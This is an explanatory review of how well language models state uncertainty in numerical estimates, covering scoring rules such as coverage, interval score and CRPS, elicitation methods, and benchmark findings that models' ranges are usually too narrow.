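# How well language models express uncertainty in numerical estimates used for decisions

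## What does it mean to state the uncertainty of a figure well?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes by predicting one piece of text after another. People ask these programs for numbers, such as what a repair will cost, how common a disease is in a region, or how many units a shop will sell next year. Often there is no exact answer to look up, so the model gives an estimate, and anyone who plans to spend money based on it needs to know how far off it could be. Statisticians and weather forecasters developed ways to state and grade this uncertainty long before language models existed, and researchers who test the models have borrowed most of them.

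### Four forms of answer

If the owner of a storm-damaged building asks a model what the repair will cost, the shortest answer is a point estimate, a single best guess such as £100,000. The owner can compare the guess with the bill later, but the figure alone doesn't show how close it is likely to be. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) rejected point estimates for this reason in *OPENESTIMATE*, a test of how well models estimate statistics from public datasets.

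An interval gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a stated probability that the truth lies between them, such as £80,000 to £120,000 with 90% probability. The 90% is the interval's nominal level. Without it the range is hard to use, because "£80,000 to £120,000" could mean the likely range or the best and worst imaginable cases. Current models produce intervals fairly readily. In *QuantSightBench*, a test of numerical forecasting (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), models such as GPT-5.1 gave a range for the population of Montreal in 2027 without being asked for one.

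A set of quantiles gives more detail than a single interval. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, so a 95th percentile of £120,000 means one chance in twenty of a larger bill. The owner might get 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of £80,000, £92,000, £100,000, £108,000 and £120,000. The 5th and 95th are the ends of the 90% interval, and the 50th can serve as the point estimate. Quantiles can also show that the uncertainty is lopsided, which matters for repairs because costs overrun more easily than they shrink. Which quantile is most useful depends on the decision.

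The fullest answer is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of possible costs. In practice it is a named shape with a few parameters. For example, a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 12 reproduces the five quantiles above almost exactly. The added detail also allows more mistakes. For quantities that cannot fall below zero and have a long upper tail, statisticians often use the log-normal distribution, whose parameters are on a logarithmic scale. Renda and colleagues warn about this in one of their prompts. If the median should be 30 dollars and a model writes 30 for the central parameter, it has specified a median of about ten trillion dollars.

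### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

A single repair bill cannot show whether a 90% interval was good, because about one in ten such intervals should miss. Testing the intervals requires comparing many of them with the actual outcomes and measuring their coverage, which is the share that contain the true value. Out of 1,000 intervals at the 90% level, about 900 should contain it.

Stated probabilities are well calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the claims given an 80% probability turn out true. For yes-or-no claims, researchers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the claims into bins by stated probability, measure the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of claims that came true, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of claims in its bin. Overconfidence means intervals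 that are too narrow, or stated confidence that exceeds accuracy, and it is the most common fault in the intervals that language models give.

Coverage alone is easy to game. Qin and Andriushchenko point out that a model that always answers "between minus infinity and plus infinity" has perfect coverage. Someone with a 90% target can look even more honest by giving nine absurdly wide intervals and one absurdly narrow one, which brings coverage to exactly 90%, but none of the ten intervals would help the owner of the building.

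The trick sacrifices sharpness, the narrowness of the intervals. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for population statistics. They divided each interval's width by its point estimate to compare sharpness across quantities of different size. By this measure, the range of £80,000 to £120,000 around £100,000 has a relative width of 0.4. But sharpness alone misleads as badly as coverage alone. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) gives the extreme case of a forecast that puts all its probability on a single point. Such a forecast is perfectly sharp and very likely badly calibrated.

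*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives the standard rule for combining calibration and sharpness, which is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes, while sharpness depends only on the forecasts. The paper uses a simulation of 10,000 rounds to show why calibration is not enough. Each round draws a "current state" at random and then an outcome scattered around that state. An ideal forecaster knows the state and bases each forecast on it. A second forecaster ignores the state and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, like someone who forecasts tomorrow's weather from the average for the month.

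The outcomes spread evenly over the percentiles of both the ideal forecaster's forecasts and the other's, so both pass the usual calibration check. Yet the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals are about 3.3 units wide and the other's about 4.7. The simulation also included a forecaster who was wrong in every round, sometimes too high, sometimes too low and sometimes too spread out, but whose errors offset one another so closely that the check barely detected them. A forecaster can therefore be well calibrated over a thousand questions and still give poor intervals on any particular kind of question.

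### Putting width and misses into one number

The interval score, also known as the Winkler score, charges a forecaster for width and for misses together:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the truth falls outside

Here α is the share of misses that the nominal level allows, so at the 90% level α is 0.10 and 2/α is 20. Lower scores are better. In thousands of pounds, the interval [80, 120] has a width of 40, and it scores 40 if the bill comes to 100. If the bill comes to 130, it is 10 above the upper end, which adds 20 × 10 = 200 and brings the score to 240. The wider interval [60, 140] contains both amounts, so it scores its width, 80, either way.

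| 90% interval | Score if the truth is 100 | Score if the truth is 130 |
|---|---|---|
| [80, 120] | 40 | 240 |
| [60, 140] | 80 | 80 |

Which interval is better depends on how likely the high bill is. If the bill could only be 100 or 130, the narrow interval would have the lower expected score as long as the chance of 130 was below one in five.

The multiplier looks arbitrary but it does precise work. Suppose a forecaster thinks of raising the upper end by one unit. That adds 1 to the score for certain, and it saves 20 if the bill lands above the new end. The move pays as long as the chance of such a bill is more than one in twenty, so the best place to stop is the forecaster's own 95th percentile. The same reasoning puts the lower end at the 5th. Nobody can expect to gain by shading the interval in either direction, and this makes the interval score a proper scoring rule: a way of scoring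 under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting true beliefs. (For yes-or-no claims the best-known proper rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0.)

The score is in the units of the quantity being estimated, so in a test that mixes repair bills with national populations, the populations would dominate the total. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms of the bounds and of the truth before scoring. On that scale, [80, 120] with a truth of 130 scores about 2.0, whether the units are thousands or millions. Honest quantiles still give the best expected score, because taking logarithms preserves order.

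Full distributions need a different score, and the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Draw the forecast as a curve F(x) that shows, for every possible cost x, the probability that the bill comes to x or less. The curve climbs from 0 to 1. When the bill arrives, draw the truth y in the same way, as a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at y. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between the curve and the step:

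CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 if x is at or above the truth and 0 otherwise. Again lower is better, and the result is in pounds. A point estimate is itself a step, and for a step the CRPS is just the size of the error: a guess of 100 scores 30 when the bill is 130. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly from 80 to 120 scores 23.3 for the same bill, and one that spreads it evenly from 60 to 140 scores 17.9. If the bill is 100 the order reverses, with scores of 0, 3.3 and 6.7.

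The scores for intervals, quantiles and distributions are closely related. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to forecast-scoring software, explains that a weighted average of interval scores approaches the CRPS as the number of equally spaced intervals grows. Two proper scores can still rank the same models differently, because they penalize errors differently. According to the guide, the CRPS penalizes over- and underconfidence about equally, whereas the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability density the forecast placed on the actual outcome, penalizes overconfidence severely.

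### Getting the uncertainty out of a model

All these measures apply to any forecast. With a language model, researchers also have to choose how to get the interval. They can ask the model for one, sample many answers and look at their spread, or read the probabilities the model assigns to its own output.

The simplest way to get a model's uncertainty is to ask for it. The result is called verbalized confidence, which *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) divides into explicit numbers and hedging language such as "probably". For a quantity, the prompt requests two bounds at a given confidence level, or a list of quantiles. Asking takes little extra computing and works with any model that returns text. But the numbers shift with the wording of the prompt and tend to be high and round, drawbacks that *Uncertainty Quantification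 for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews. The same text-generating process also produces both the answer and the stated confidence, so the confidence may be right on average and still reveal little about what produced one particular answer.

Sampling means asking a model the same question many times. When answers can only match or differ, the share of runs that give the most common answer serves as the confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this measure, known as self-consistency. It suits cost estimates poorly, because £98,000 and £101,000 would count as a disagreement. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), a study of order-of-magnitude estimates, describes the natural alternative of taking quantiles of the repeated answers. With 100 runs, a 90% interval goes roughly from the fifth-lowest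 answer to the fifth-highest. This takes 100 runs instead of one, and the interval's width depends partly on the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each run.

A more serious problem with sampling is that a model can return the same wrong figure every time. MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* objects that repetition measures a model's self-confidence, and a model can be confident and wrong. Repeated draws also reproduce systematic error without exposing it, as in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026). That paper used labels from a language model to train a statistical classifier on voters' names, then drew repeatedly from the classifier's probabilities to put intervals around racial gaps in turnout, income and party registration. The intervals contained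 the true gap in five of twelve cases for turnout and income, and in none of six for party registration.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words and numbers, and before each one it computes a probability for every candidate. Epstein and colleagues used these probabilities to build intervals. Their questions had powers of ten as answers, so they could restrict the reply to a whole number. They read off the probabilities of the most likely first tokens and rescaled them to sum to one. They then collected integers, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passed a target such as 90%, and took the lowest and highest as the ends of the interval.

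Token probabilities are harder to use for a repair estimate of £104,750, because the figure spans several tokens. If the model has already written out working that arrives at £104,750, it will give the final digits a probability close to 1, however unreliable the working was. Token probabilities are also not necessarily well calibrated. In the study of voters' names, GPT-4o's had an expected calibration error of 0.16 in Florida, compared with 0.03 for the trained classifier.

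Many closed models, which people can use only through a company's interface, do not expose token probabilities. Epstein and colleagues could apply their method to only one of their closed models, GPT-4o-mini. Users' reports suggest that newer models are often more restrictive. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", although GPT-5.1 still returned some. (Logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities, and reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer.) Another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, traces the gap back to o1-preview, an early reasoning model. On Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reports that these models lack the logprobs that Gemini 2.5 Flash provided. Somebody who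 wants a range from a closed model will usually have to ask the model for one or pay for repeated runs.

### Spread, sampling error and the model's own doubt

Even a carefully worded request for a 90% interval can leave unclear whether the interval should cover an individual case or the average. Suppose a survey of 100 comparable repairs found an average cost of £100,000, with a standard deviation of £30,000. If costs follow a bell curve, about 90% of individual repairs cost between £51,000 and £149,000. The average is known much more precisely, because high and low costs partly cancel out across the 100 repairs. Its standard error is £30,000/√100, or £3,000, so the 90% range for sampling error runs from about £95,000 to £105,000.

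The model also has its own uncertainty, because its training text may not have included the survey, or may have mixed it with older prices and prices from other regions. A fair 90% interval for the average might then be £70,000 to £140,000, which can't be calculated from the survey alone.

The right range depends on the question. If someone asks for the average cost, the range should cover only the uncertainty about that average. The owner of one damaged building needs a range that also covers the variation between buildings, since the cost for that building may be higher or lower than for most. Statisticians use "aleatoric" for variation that more data would not remove and "epistemic" for uncertainty that more data could reduce.

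Prompts differ in how clearly they separate these kinds of uncertainty. Renda and colleagues told the models to express "uncertainty about the population-level parameter, not the variation across individual observations". Hobor and colleagues also wanted the models' own uncertainty, but in one sample question they asked for the percentage of Germans with an extreme personality score and "a 95% confidence interval". In statistics textbooks, that phrase refers to sampling error. If 40% of 500 survey respondents say yes, the textbook interval is roughly 36% to 44%, and a model could give an interval that wide around a guess that is 20 points off. A narrow interval in such a test may reflect overconfidence or a literal reading of the request.

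Researchers often check a model's intervals against survey results, which also have sampling error. Suppose the real population figure is 40%, and a model gives a range of 39% to 41%. The result of a 500-person survey would fall inside that range only about one time in three, so the model would usually be marked wrong even though its range contained the real figure. Sampling error of this size can explain misses of two or three points, but it cannot plausibly explain a miss of ten.

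## How often does the true value fall inside the ranges that models give?

Researchers have checked many thousands of ranges from language models against known answers. When they ask for ranges that have at least a 90% chance of containing the true value, the ranges contain it less often than that in nearly every case, but the shortfall varies widely. The best model's ranges in one test contained the true value nearly 80% of the time, while the worst model's ranges in another did so only 9% of the time. Much of the difference comes from the questions, and some may come from the wording of the request, so no single figure describes how overconfident models are.

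### Forecasts and population statistics

The best results come from forecasting. For QuantSightBench, Qin and Andriushchenko tested eleven models on 1,000 numerical questions they generated from news articles. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The questions cover business, politics, transport, crime and sport, and one asks for the silver market's supply deficit in 2025. In the main version of the test, a model could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025 before giving a 90% interval.

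No model's 90% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 (76.4%) and GPT-5.4 (75.3%), while GLM-4.7 (62.7%) and DeepSeek v3.2 (61.5%) had the lowest. Over 1,000 questions, Gemini's intervals missed the true value 209 times and DeepSeek's missed it 385 times, compared with the roughly 100 misses expected from 90% intervals. Chance can move each coverage figure by about three points in either direction, so the order of the top few models is uncertain, but every model fell short of 90% by more than chance can explain.

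Coverage may be even lower for real forecasts if many of the test questions could be answered from memory or from the articles the models could search. Qin and Andriushchenko tried to filter out such questions, but two of the three examples they print seem to be of this kind. One asks how much yearly climate finance developed countries agreed to provide by 2035, which governments had settled at $300 billion in November 2024. Another asks for the number of confirmed deaths in the Air India crash at Ahmedabad, which happened in June 2025, well within the period the searchable articles cover.

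Models did far worse on population statistics. Hobor and colleagues wrote 400 questions, 100 from each of four sources: a personality survey covering many countries, a US health survey, an international database on conditions such as diabetes, and job-market data from the recruitment site Glassdoor. They calculated the answers for particular subgroups from the raw data, so that a model could not just repeat a published number. Eleven models each gave a best guess and a 95% interval for each question. These intervals should contain the true figure about 95% of the time, but they did so between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings.

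The choice of models explains only part of this gap, because some models took both tests. Claude Opus 4.5's 95% intervals covered 42.6% of the population statistics. In a version of the forecasting test with background information but no search, its 90% intervals covered between 65% and 73%. Its coverage was therefore at least 20 points lower on the population statistics, even though its stated confidence level was higher there.

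Wording may explain some of the shortfall, if models took Hobor and colleagues' request for "a 95% confidence interval" to mean sampling error alone. Qin and Andriushchenko's forecasting prompt is harder to misread this way. It requests a "prediction interval", describes the model as a calibrated forecaster, and recommends wide intervals when a search finds nothing relevant. Hobor and colleagues did not try a second wording, so nobody knows how much of the shortfall it would remove.

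The questions also differ in how much information a model can use to answer them. This year's silver deficit is often close to last year's, which a background note or news article may mention. A model has much less information for estimating the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious, as one question in the population test requires.

### Asking for more certainty

When a value outside the range would do serious harm, a user might ask for a 99% range instead of a 90% one. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the 99% range should be about 1.6 times as wide. With small models from 2024 and 2025, asking for the 99% range barely changes how often the range contains the true value.

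The clearest evidence comes from FermiEval, a set of 1,000 questions that Epstein and colleagues took from a school science competition, using half for testing. The answers are estimates to the nearest power of ten, such as 10¹¹ pounds for the weight of all the ants on Earth. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model gave each range as two whole-number exponents. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the listed answer 63% of the time when the prompt specified 90% confidence, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. The average across the models at 99% was about 65%.

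Some of those misses come from errors in the answer key. The key gives 10¹³ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The state has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny covers about 2.9 square centimetres, so the number is about 4 × 10¹⁴. The test would count a correct answer of "between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵" as wrong. But such errors cannot explain most of the shortfall, because coverage against the same key rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels when Epstein and colleagues built intervals from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities instead of asking the model for them. Those probabilities implied more uncertainty than the ranges the model wrote. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the written ranges are too narrow because a model answers as if the tails of its distribution did not exist.

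Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, found the same flat pattern over a wider span of levels. They collected 6,926 questions with numerical answers from existing tests of finance, medicine and general knowledge, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini for ranges at five levels from 60% to 95%. On a bell curve, a 95% range is more than twice as wide as a 60% range. These are the shares of GPT-4o-mini's ranges that contained the answer:

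| Questions | 60% requested | 80% requested | 95% requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17.0% | 18.3% | 21.1% |
| Medicine | 60.4% | 60.6% | 60.3% |
| General knowledge | 68.9% | 68.1% | 67.1% |

The general-knowledge ranges contained the answer about equally often at the 60% and 95% levels, so they were slightly too cautious at 60% and badly overconfident at 95%. The finance ranges contained the answer so rarely that something else is probably wrong. Those questions come from a test of reasoning about company reports, but the prompt, as Bahaj and colleagues describe it, has no place for the report.

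Bahaj and colleagues also report practically no correlation between the width of a range and the requested confidence level. This evidence is weakened by the spread of the answers, which run from single digits to almost ten trillion, so a few enormous ranges can hide any widening in the rest. The flat hit rates do not have this problem, and they also suggest that models barely widen their ranges when asked for more confidence.

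Larger, newer models do widen their ranges when asked for a higher confidence level, but not enough. Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. For all three models, coverage was below the target at every level, and the gap grew as the target rose. A 95% range from these models is still more likely to contain the true value than an 80% range.

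Ranges contain the true value less often when the prompt doesn't state a confidence level. When Qin and Andriushchenko removed "90%" from the prompt, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. The average interval score also worsened by more than half for both. If a user assumes that an unlabelled range means "90% sure", the true value will therefore fall outside it more often than if they had asked for a 90% range.

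In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models played panels of experts who estimated how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given other agents' results. GPT-5.1's estimates were off by only about five percentage points on average, but the panels' "plausibility ranges" are hard to interpret because they have no stated confidence level. The ranges contained the true rate in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks, and a reader can't tell whether 39% is too low. The paper cautions against reading them as calibrated intervals.

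### Large numbers and unfamiliar subjects

Within a single test, models' ranges miss the true value much more often on some questions than on others. Qin and Andriushchenko grouped forecasts by the size of the true answer. When the answer was between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained it more than 80% of the time. When it was above 100,000, most models' ranges contained it less than 65% of the time, and several models' ranges did so less than half the time.

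Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble with scale. That may be right, but the size of a number depends on its unit. A repair bill of £100,000 is also £0.1 million, and changing the unit does not make it harder to predict. Small and large answers also tend to differ in subject. Small ones are often counts, such as goals or medals, where a range from 2 to 6 covers a good share of the plausible outcomes, while large ones are more likely to be revenues, populations or crowd sizes. Asking the same question in different units would separate the effect of the number from the effect of the subject, but they did not try this.

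Models adjust their ranges to difficulty to some extent. In the forecasting test, every model tended to give wider ranges, relative to the true answer, when its central estimate was further off. Users have reason to trust a range less when the model searched longer to produce it. Coverage was about 86% on questions where the models stopped after one round of search and reasoning, and about 65% where they went through five. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute the difference to the difficulty of the questions, since models search longer when the answer is hard to find.

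When a range misses the true value, it can miss by a lot. In the forecasting test, 24.7% of GPT-5.4's intervals missed, and its average interval score was 7.32 on the logarithmic scale described in the previous section. If the upper end of a typical range was 2.7 times the lower end, the width would contribute 1 to the score and penalties for misses would contribute the other 6.32, or about 25.6 per miss. At 20 points for each unit of logarithmic distance, the average miss would be 1.28 units beyond the nearer end of the range, which is a factor of about 3.6. For the owner of the damaged building, that would be a range that stops at £120,000 and a bill of £430,000. A few absurd answers, for example in the wrong units, could be raising the average, but we can't tell from the published scores.

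On the US health survey, Hobor and colleagues found that the models' median guess was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. When guesses are that low, modest ranges around them will miss many of the true values, whatever confidence level the prompt asks for. Hobor and colleagues think the models fall back on low figures when they are unsure. They compared the models with a baseline that always answers 50%. The models beat it on 97.5% of the questions about rare conditions (below 20%) but on only 57.8% of those about common ones (above 50%).

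This comparison is a little unfair to the models. A guess of 50% is far off for a rare condition but often fairly close for a common one, so any sensible forecaster would beat it less often on common conditions. The models also cannot have fallen back on a low figure every time, because they beat the 50% guess on more than half of the conditions whose true figure was above 50%, where a constant answer of 18% would never win. The gap between the two medians is stronger evidence than this comparison.

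Even a wide range can miss the true value if its centre is far off. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well eight models could predict the performance of various algorithms. The models' ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the algorithms' actual confidence intervals, yet the median model's ranges contained only 13.9% of the true values. Ranges drawn at random contained 36.5%, and only one model, a version of Claude, did slightly better, at 39.4%. The width of the models' ranges is a less serious fault than most models' failure to match random ranges, because a guess is subject to far more uncertainty than the measurement noise that a confidence interval reflects.

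### Bigger models, longer reasoning and web search

Model size made the clearest difference in the population-statistics test. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with only 9.5% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus's estimates were also closer, with a median error of about 23% of the true value, compared with about 90% for Haiku. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly as far off as Haiku, with median errors of 80% to 89%, which is strange because it did tolerably well at forecasting. Answers in the wrong units, such as 0.4 instead of 40%, would produce errors of this size. Hobor and colleagues do not report checking for this, so the lowest coverage figures are somewhat suspect.

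In the forecasting test, newer models generally beat older ones from the same company, though sometimes only slightly. GPT-5.4's ranges contained the true value 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1, which had the better interval score.

The evidence on reasoning effort conflicts. This is a setting that controls how much working a model does before it answers. Qin and Andriushchenko varied it in the version of their test with background information, and found that more effort generally raised the coverage of the 90% intervals:

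| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

Opus 4.5 gained seven points, the only large change. The other changes are two or three points, small enough that chance may explain some of them. GPT-5.1 did slightly worse at high effort than at low.

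Hobor and colleagues found that more reasoning effort widened the ranges but had no reliable effect on coverage when they pooled their reasoning models. OPENESTIMATE, the earlier test of estimates from public datasets, also found that effort made little difference. At low effort in the comparison by Hobor and colleagues, however, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable answer to 88.8% of the questions because it used up its text allowance first, and Gemini 3 Pro failed on 21.5%. The questions they did answer tended to be easier, which makes low effort look better than it was and may hide a benefit of more effort.

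In contrast to the forecasting test, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found that larger reasoning budgets made models' calibration worse. The models had to guess how confident climate scientists were in statements from reports by the UN's climate panel. The models answered with confidence labels, so the result is only indirect evidence about numerical ranges.

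These findings are easier to reconcile if reasoning helps mainly when the model has relevant information. A forecaster with background notes can look for trends and past values. Many exam questions contain everything needed for the calculation, and Bahaj and colleagues saw a large effect on them. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step raised its average hit rate on general-knowledge questions from 68.0% to 80.5%, though the older GPT-3.5-turbo did not improve. If a model has never seen the health data for a subgroup, more reasoning cannot supply them. This explanation fits the results on numerical ranges, but none of the studies tested it directly.

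Findings on whether search helps also conflict. In the forecasting test, access to news articles improved coverage and interval scores, mostly for weaker models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. Hobor and colleagues ran a smaller test of web search, with 25 questions from each source and low reasoning effort, and found that it made guesses worse overall. Models came closer to the truth with search than without it on only 39.8% of questions. Median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by about half for GPT-5.2, but on just 32 questions, too few to rule out chance.

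The experiment is preliminary. Its methods section lists six models but its results cover four, and it measured how far off the guesses were, not how often the ranges contained the true value. Still, search would plausibly help less here, because Hobor and colleagues chose statistics that do not appear in published sources. A search would tend to find a similar figure for another year, country or age group, and a model may rely on that figure too heavily. Search is better suited to news forecasts, because an article about the right company or event is usually relevant even if it is a few months old.

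### Comparison with people

Psychologists tested people's ranges this way long before anyone tested those of language models, and Bahaj and colleagues took their method from that research. People can be overconfident by overrating their own performance, ranking themselves above others, or giving ranges that are too narrow. Of these, narrow ranges are the most consistent finding in the literature that Bahaj and colleagues review, and language models give them too.

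It is unclear whether models' ranges miss the true value more often than people's do. Bahaj and colleagues, Qin and Andriushchenko, Hobor and colleagues, and Epstein and colleagues did not put their questions to people. Comparing models with people from other experiments would not resolve this, because coverage can depend heavily on the questions. Opus 4.5's coverage differed by more than 20 points between two sets of questions, so a gap of that size between people and models could come entirely from their having answered different questions.

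In experiments with people, participants gave better ranges after seeing other participants' answers. On general knowledge questions, Bahaj and colleagues found no such improvement when they showed GPT-4o-mini three of its own earlier ranges for each question and asked it to pick the best and propose a better one. The ranges it picked contained the true value about as often as before (67.5%), and the new ones it proposed did so less often (58.9%). The comparison is imperfect because other people bring their own knowledge, while a model's earlier answers all come from the same source.

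### Ranges that models calculate from data

The newest models in the forecasting and population tests are Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 come from a different kind of task, in which the model has a dataset and calculates the range. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models artificial datasets, each with a story explaining the variables, and had them write and run their own code. In many tasks, the models had to estimate how much one variable changes another and give a 95% interval. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew the true effect exactly.

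The models were still overconfident when their estimates involved calculation. Across all twelve models, 39% of 2,231 intervals contained the true value. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score on the more realistic of the two exams, reached 46%. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 had the highest coverage, so closed models did not lead here as they had in the forecasting test.

The intervals were much less reliable when the data was poor. With clean data, 79% of them contained the true effect. In the hardest datasets, where some variables were available only as noisy measurements, with exact values for a small share of the rows, 29% did. Many real figures are closer to the hard case. For example, a shop may have exact sales records, but it usually has to estimate how many customers wanted an item that was out of stock.

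In about 72% of the misses, the model's estimate was within 25% of the true effect, but the interval around it was too narrow. The typical interval in this group would have had to be 2.7 times as wide to include the true effect. For GPT-5.5 and the small open model Gemma 4 26B, the factor was between six and eight. Leban and colleagues inspected the code that eight leading models wrote and found that nearly all the failed answers used standard statistical formulas, as did the successful ones. A range can therefore be too narrow even when the model uses a standard formula. These formulas readily account for the error from having a limited number of rows, but they include the error from noisy measurements only if the analyst builds it in.

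Most of the remaining misses occurred because the estimate itself was far from the true value, and some of these estimates changed between runs. In one dataset with a true effect of 0.42, Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in three successive runs. Models could not determine from the data how to adjust for a confounding variable, and different adjustments gave very different answers. Repeating the analysis reveals this kind of uncertainty, which the interval from a single run can leave out.

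## Do the central figures lean too high or too low?

Running a question again can expose errors that change from run to run, but it can't expose bias, which is error that leans the same way every time and so does not average out. Suppose a model estimates the cost of 50 repairs and each estimate is £15,000 off. If half are too high and half too low, the total is about right. If all of them are too low, the budget is £750,000 short.

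### Measuring bias

The simplest measure is the mean signed error, which is the average of each estimate minus the true value. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) applied it to essay grades from language models and found that the grades ran about one point too low on one collection of essays. The paper also calculated how many essays a tester needs to tell a bias from chance, which was 515 in one case where the bias was small compared with the scatter. As a rough rule, the number of cases needed is (1.96 × scatter ÷ bias)². If a model's repair estimates scatter by 30%, detecting a 20% bias takes about nine repairs, and detecting a 5% bias takes nearly 140.

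The largest quantities can dominate an average of signed errors, as they can with interval scores. Signed errors also treat doubling and halving unequally. For a true cost of 100, estimates of 50 and 200 have signed errors of −50 and +100. The usual remedy is the log ratio, ln(estimate ÷ truth), which is −0.69 and +0.69 for these estimates, so the two errors cancel. An average log ratio of −0.22 means estimates are typically about 20% too low.

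If a model gives a whole distribution, a tester can divide it into four quarters of equal probability and count how often the true value falls in each, which should be 25% of the time. If too many true values fall in the lowest quarter, the model's figures are probably too high. The tester also needs to check the highest quarter, because overconfidence puts too many true values in both. If the model is unbiased but its stated spread is half what it should be, about 37% of true values fall in the lowest quarter and 37% in the highest.

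Biases that offset each other can also produce an average error of zero. For example, a model could overestimate the cost of repairs to wooden houses by 10% and underestimate it for brick houses by 10%. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) makes this point about research that uses labels from language models. The labels give unbiased results only if their errors average zero within every combination of the variables under study, and different models are likely to fail this condition in different ways.

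### What OPENESTIMATE found

Renda and colleagues released OPENESTIMATE in October 2025 to test how well models estimate figures they could reason about but probably not recall. They computed 178 averages from three datasets: 43 about jobs from Glassdoor, 61 about company finance from the database PitchBook, and 74 about health from a US government survey. Most were averages for subgroups, which a program defined by picking one to three conditions at random. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a certain range. The program kept a subgroup only if its average differed from the overall average by at least 5%, so a model could not do well just by giving the overall average.

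The models answered with a normal or log-normal distribution, or with a beta distribution for proportions. Renda and colleagues also estimated each average from five rows drawn at random from the same subgroup, such as five patients, and compared the errors. The models' distributions were about as accurate as these five-row estimates, so someone with records of five comparable cases could do about as well without a model.

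That figure averages quite different results. For company finance, the distributions from o4-mini, a small reasoning model, had almost the same CRPS as the five-row estimates. For health they were 17% worse, and for jobs they were 2.4 times as bad, although no other model did better on jobs. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, misread units so often that Renda and colleagues dropped it from the main analysis.

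They also measured how often o4-mini's central figure was closer to the truth than an estimate from 5, 10, 20 or 30 rows. Then they combined the model's distribution with the same rows and checked how often the combination beat the rows alone:

| Rows | Jobs: model alone | Jobs: combined | Companies: model alone | Companies: combined | Health: model alone | Health: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
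| 5 | 37.0% | 71.4% | 50.8% | 69.6% | 74.3% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 21.7% | 69.0% | 50.8% | 76.5% | 59.5% | 65.1% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 68.1% | 49.2% | 80.1% | 47.3% | 56.6% |
| 30 | 8.7% | 70.5% | 50.8% | 81.6% | 37.8% | 50.4% |

On health, o4-mini's estimates were more accurate than an average of five patients about three-quarters of the time, but less accurate than an average of 30 patients more than half the time. On company finance, averaging more companies did not change how often the model was more accurate. A likely reason is that a few companies raise enormous sums, so even an average of 30 companies can be far off.

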